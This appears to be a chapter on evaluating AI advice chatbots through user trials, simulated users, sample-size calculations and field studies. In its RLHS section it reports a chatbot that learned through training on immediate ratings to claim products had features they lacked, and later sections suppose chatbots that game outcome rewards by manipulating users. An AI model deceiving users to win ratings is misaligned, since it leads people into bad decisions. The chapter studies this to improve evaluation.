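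Bean and colleagues compared each of three models' exam scores with its users' success rates on ten scenarios, making 30 comparisons. The exam score was higher than the users' success rate at naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their success rate at choosing the right step in 26. Exam scores and users' success were also largely unrelated, so the exam did little to predict where users would do best. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

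Part of the mismatch may arise because picking a listed answer in an American exam is a different task from choosing between a GP and an ambulance, and because some scenarios had few matching questions (only six for tinnitus). *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same 396 questions, on mathematics, physics and moral judgements, for models and people. Participants had to chat with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B before answering.

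GPT-4o by itself was right 25 percentage points more often than the smaller model. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between the two models on test scores would have greatly overestimated how much its users would gain from the better one. The scores also didn't reliably show which questions people would get right. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if users did as well as the model.

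Only 34% of the conversations resembled the test, with the user copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. Many users asked something related but left out necessary information. Chang and colleagues found that when users ended up with a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right by itself, the chatbot had given them the right answer just 36% of the time. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Exam scores measure neither loss, so a developer can't use them to decide which one to work on.

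### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person. Using one at least adds a conversation to the test. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told the model it had no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions as the human participants.

Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right step 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 44.2% and less than 34.5% of the time, respectively. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right step or all ten chose a wrong one, so running ten gave little more information than running one.

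An inflated average would matter less if simulated patients struggled with the same scenarios as people. To check, the researchers fitted a line relating the two sets of results for each chatbot. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people also did 10 points better on average. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the right step, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, these estimates are imprecise, and one interval extends to 0.5. There could still be a moderate relationship, but not one that a developer should rely on.

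The simulated patients all ran on one old model, but newer models don't reliably simulate people better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers trying to change a flight or return an order. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and seldom objected when the system made a mistake. They also rated the service more favourably than people did. On an index of how closely they resembled human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Generally more capable models were not consistently better at playing users.

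Results can also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a system's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points between simulators. The simulated users were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

These faults could make conditional advice look better or worse than it is. The chatbot has no missing information to point out if a simulated Ruth mentions her mother in the first message. But if the simulation withholds that fact, a cooperative Ruth will read the condition, apply it correctly and change her mind. The developer needs to find out whether real people do so.

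### A cheap first screen

Simulation is still worth using before a trial. If a developer has 20 possible wordings for conditional advice, testing each on 1,560 people (a number explained below) would take 31,200 participants. Simulated users can try all 20 overnight, and nobody is harmed if one wording produces dangerous advice.

The developer could give each simulated user a fact that changes the right answer and tell it not to mention that fact unless asked. She could then discard any wording with which the chatbot doesn't name the missing fact, or adds pointless conditions when nothing is missing. The remaining wordings would still need testing with real users, because this step covers only what doesn't depend on human behaviour.

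Training simulators on real users' conversations improves them. After Chang and colleagues trained one on conversations from their study, the correlation between its accuracy and people's on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for the smaller model. Before this training, the simulator made too few mistakes and predicted people's accuracy less well than testing the models without a user, which gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. For the smaller model, even the trained simulator was only slightly better than testing the model alone.

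In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether better user simulators lead to better chatbots. They trained copies of a small model in conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the copy trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained original in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator based on real users' messages in 58%. The study measured people's preferences, so it doesn't show that either copy would help anyone decide.

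### A trial of conditional advice

To find out whether conditional advice helps, a developer needs to test it on people making a decision. An experiment with a set task is the best place to start, because the researchers know the right answer and can safely give wrong advice. The following design is a hypothetical example.

Each participant reads a page about a household with £3,000 to spare, two loans of £3,000 that are both due in a year, and a choice of two savings accounts. Loan A charges 7% interest and Loan B 6%, while the accounts pay 4% and 3%. The participant has to choose how the household should use the money to be best off after a year, and gets a £2 bonus for the right answer.

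Paying off Loan A saves £210 in interest and paying off Loan B saves £180, but Loan A's lender may charge for early repayment. If the charge is more than £30, paying off Loan B is better. The charge is on the page, in a paragraph of loan terms that people could easily overlook.

Chance assigns participants to one of three groups:

- **No chatbot.** They can use a calculator and a search engine, as everyone in the trial can.
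- **Ordinary chatbot.** It recommends paying off Loan A because it has the highest interest rate.
- **Conditional advice.** The chatbot makes the same recommendation but adds: "This assumes the lender charges no more than £30 for early repayment. If it charges more, pay off Loan B."

Comparing the two chatbot groups shows what the condition adds, and comparing each with the group without a chatbot shows whether either version is better than what people would otherwise do. Participants in both chatbot groups send a prepared question that gives the interest rates but not the charge, so that the chatbot lacks the same fact every time. The trial therefore can't show how often people would leave out the charge themselves.

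In half the cases, the advice is correct. In a quarter, it is wrong because the lender charges £60. In the last quarter, there is no charge, but the chatbot has misread Loan B's rate as 8% and recommends paying that loan off. These last cases matter because a condition about one gap could make people less alert to other errors, just as people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment checked plans less carefully after answering the chatbot's questions. Afterwards, the researchers tell everyone which advice was wrong, so that nobody applies it to a real loan.

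Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their plan, which is called *preregistration*. In it, they name one main outcome, the share of right decisions among everyone assigned to each group, and state the rules for excluding people. Secondary outcomes are acceptance of correct and wrong advice, money lost, time taken and satisfaction. Without such a plan, researchers could test 20 outcomes and report whichever improved. If the measure had no effect and the 20 results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was statistically significant.

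When a technical fault stopped two of the Oxford trial's chatbots from replying, Bean and colleagues had to replace 98 participants and change their preregistered rule for when to stop recruiting. They reported both changes, so readers can judge whether either affected the result.

The trial might produce these results:

| Advice | Share of cases | Right decisions with ordinary chatbot | Right decisions with conditional advice |
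|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Wrong because of the charge | 25% | 10% | 36% |
| Wrong because of the misread rate | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| All cases | 100% | 45% | 50% |

Conditional advice raises the share of right decisions by 5 points, but half the advice in the trial was wrong. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and its mistakes were evenly split between the two kinds, the share would be 73.0% with the ordinary chatbot and 72.4% with conditional advice, so the measure would do slightly more harm than good. The researchers should report results for each kind of case separately and recalculate the overall share of right decisions for the error rate they expect in use.

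### How many people the trial needs

If the true shares of right decisions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from using a 5% two-sided test, which would wrongly find a difference, in either direction, in 5% of trials of a useless measure. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 45% to 50%,

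*n* = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

So the trial needs about 1,560 people per group, or 4,680 in all, if each person makes one decision. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small effect takes a very large sample.

| Right decisions without and with the measure | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 45% and 60% | 170 |
| 45% and 55% | 390 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,560 |
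| 45% and 47% | 9,730 |

Many of the experiments described earlier were much smaller than this. The Oxford trial had 600 responses per group. Even if all had come from different people, a comparison between one chatbot and the control group would have had only a 41% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the choice of step. The lack of a detected difference therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

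The invented trial is also too small to detect the fall from 80% to 78% when the advice is correct. That fall makes the measure useless with a better chatbot. Detecting it would take about 6,500 people per group who all receive correct advice, and the trial has only 780. If a small loss of this kind could outweigh the benefit, the researchers need a larger trial, or they have to admit that they don't know whether the measure helps overall.

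A trial needs fewer people if each person makes several decisions, but it needs more decisions in total, because someone who is careful once will probably be careful again. The total rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)·ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With four decisions each and a ρ of 0.2, the trial needs 1.6 times as many decisions, but only about 620 people per group instead of the 1,560 needed with one decision each.

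DuBois and Guzman (2026), in *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, preregistered a trial in which each participant makes nine decisions. For each decision, participants pick the best of five second-hand listings, some of which have warning signs such as an implausible discount. They work either with a chatbot of their choice or without help, and the researchers compare the participants' choices with those of ten hired experts on scams. The plan has many good features, including the use of participants' choices as the main outcome, but it has only about 50 people per group. If ρ is 0.2 and 45% of choices are right at baseline, a trial of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more.

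### Who benefits, and for how long

An average can hide opposite effects. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes a field experiment by Otis and colleagues in which 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs could get business advice from an AI assistant. Revenue and profit rose by more than 15% among those whose businesses had been doing better than most but fell by nearly 10% among the rest, so the average effect was a small gain. The weaker performers were more likely to adopt generic advice, such as cutting prices, even when it didn't suit their business.

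Researchers could test participants' financial knowledge before the loan trial, then compare the measure's effects on people with high and low knowledge. But to detect a 5-point difference between the effects on two equal halves, the trial would need four times as many people, about 6,240 per group. Researchers who look at many subgroups in a smaller trial will probably find a difference by chance. They should name one or two subgroups in advance and treat differences in any others as ideas for another trial.

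The effect may also fade, because people may read the first few conditions carefully and then start skipping them. Participants should therefore return after two weeks and after two months to make new decisions, staying in their original groups. At the final session, half of the conditional-advice group could get the ordinary chatbot instead. If they still looked for early repayment charges, they would have learned something that lasts without the measure.

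Getting people to come back is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people who use chatbots for companionship, and only 439 of 1,182 participants (37.1%) completed the follow-up about a year later. If 60% of participants return for the last session of the loan trial, the trial has to start with 2,600 people per group to end with 1,560.

The groups may no longer be comparable if the conditions annoy some people into dropping out. Researchers can adjust for the characteristics they have recorded, and they can check whether their conclusion would still hold if everyone who left had chosen badly. Paying people enough to return is better than either method.

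### Trials in people's own lives

Researchers need a field trial to learn whether someone would read a condition about her own loan, because a set task can't show this. In a field trial, people use the chatbot for real decisions, and the researchers find out later what they did. The researchers can't plant wrong advice as they could in a set task, and they often won't know which choice was right.

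*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied parents deciding whether to vaccinate their children against HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Medical authorities recommend the vaccination. The researchers randomised 180 Chinese school classes, so that parents in the same class would all be in the same group. Parents in half the classes could talk to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, while the others received only the usual local information.

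The analysis included 2,671 parents. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the control group. Most of these were bookings, and the researchers didn't follow up for long enough to learn how many parents kept them. Stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. If the researchers had measured only intentions, they would have concluded that the chatbot didn't work.

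The trial measured behaviour, but it compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so we can't tell which feature made the difference. To test a measure, researchers need to give both groups a chatbot. Vaccination is a suitable outcome only because there is a strong case for getting vaccinated. If researchers counted how many people moved to Bristol, they would learn how persuasive the chatbot was, but not whether people chose well.

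A trial in Kenya went further and followed patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an assistant running on GPT-4o in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As the officers typed their notes, the assistant checked them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The control group used the same records system without the assistant.

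The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Researchers followed up by phone on days 3 and 14, and doctors judged each reported failure. Neither the researchers nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in.

The analysis covered 9,347 visits. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the assistant and 2.0% of those without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because visits with and without the assistant were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of the visits with the assistant and 9% of those without.

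The assistant improved the officers' notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant, and the result was similar for treatment plans. Better notes may lead to better health, but this trial didn't establish that they did. One reason may be that officers didn't always act on its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full and another 57.3% in part.

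The trial was also too small to reliably detect the effect the measure may have had. The researchers planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but their adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group, or about 16,000 with the researchers' allowance for similar results among patients of the same officer. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

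The assistant advised clinicians, so the trial can't show whether patients would do better by consulting a chatbot themselves. A trained person decided what to type and could reject bad advice, and the patients never saw the screen. Researchers could use the same methods with the public, including phone calls from people who don't know which group the patient is in.

### Why ratings can't replace outcomes

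Satisfaction surveys cost much less than phoning users two weeks later. In the Kenyan trial, the median score among the 826 patients who completed one was 4 out of 5 both with and without the assistant, so the scores did not reflect even the improvement in the notes. Users can also rate the worse of two chatbots higher.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small Llama model to advise shoppers. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had seen whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. They then recruited 200 people and gave each a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement,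 they rated the chatbot again and could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

(A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price.)

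Users rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. But those who used the version trained on immediate ratings would have done better on average to buy nothing. That version had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Users rate a conversation partly by how well they expect things to turn out, and a chatbot can raise that expectation without improving the outcome. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measurement stops being a good guide once people, or in this case a training process, optimize for it.

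People's immediate ratings correlated with how good their decisions were for the more honest chatbot, which was trained on later ratings, but there was no significant correlation for the other chatbot. A company can't tell from satisfaction alone which kind of chatbot it has.

The size of the effect may differ in current products. The models were small and old, and a language model playing the shopper produced the ratings used to train them. Simulated users tend to be too easily pleased, so training on their immediate ratings may have rewarded false claims more than training on real people's ratings would.

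### Training on consequences

The same experiment suggests a way to train a chatbot on the consequences of its advice without waiting for them to happen. In *hindsight simulation*, the chatbot advises a real or simulated user, who then makes a choice. A second model predicts what would happen next, and the rater sees this prediction before rating the advice. Training rewards the advice that gets the better rating.

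The predicted outcome can be imperfect, but it must not depend on what the chatbot told the user. The chatbot can then get a better rating only by leading the user to a better choice, not by making the television sound better than it is. Liang and colleagues found that the method also improved decisions in simulated tests on restaurants and online courses. In all three settings, the researchers could check the choice against a table of facts. No such table exists for Ruth's future, and a model without information about her mother would predict a happy move to Bristol.

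A company could instead ask users months later how things had turned out and train on their answers. It would face four problems.

**Chance.** Suppose one way of advising people about jobs leads to a good outcome 60% of the time and another 55% of the time. By the formula above, a company would need about 1,530 outcomes for each to tell them apart reliably. If it rewarded advice based on a single outcome, it would often reward bad advice that turned out well. Simulation has an advantage because a model can generate many possible futures for the same choice and average them, whereas Ruth's actual choice has only one outcome.

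If Ruth is happier after moving, the cause might be the chatbot, her new manager or a friend who told her to go. People who answer a survey a year later also differ from those who don't. A company can isolate the chatbot's contribution only with a field trial that randomly varies the advice and compares everyone who received each version.

Following up on users raises privacy problems. To learn how someone's loan or headache turned out, a company needs their contact details and perhaps their bank or medical records, long after the conversation. The Kenyan researchers removed names, contact details and identity numbers before the notes reached the model, and patients gave written consent to follow-up. A company could do the same, and keep the outcome data away from advertising and sales. But people with debts or embarrassing symptoms may still refuse, and the chatbot would then learn mostly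 from people with less sensitive problems.

Rewarding a chatbot for any outcome can go wrong in the same way as rewarding it for satisfaction did. A chatbot rewarded for low regret could advise everyone against making changes, because people seldom find out what they missed. One rewarded for fewer hospital visits could talk people out of going. If Ruth kept using the chatbot after she moved, it could persuade her that the move had gone well before the company asked her about it. Hindsight simulation avoids this last risk by keeping the predicted outcome separate from the conversation, but with real users, the conversation can influence how they remember the outcome.

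A company that trains a chatbot on one outcome should judge the result by other outcomes, such as account balances or medical records that the chatbot can't influence by talking. It should also leave the final trial to researchers who don't benefit if the measure succeeds.
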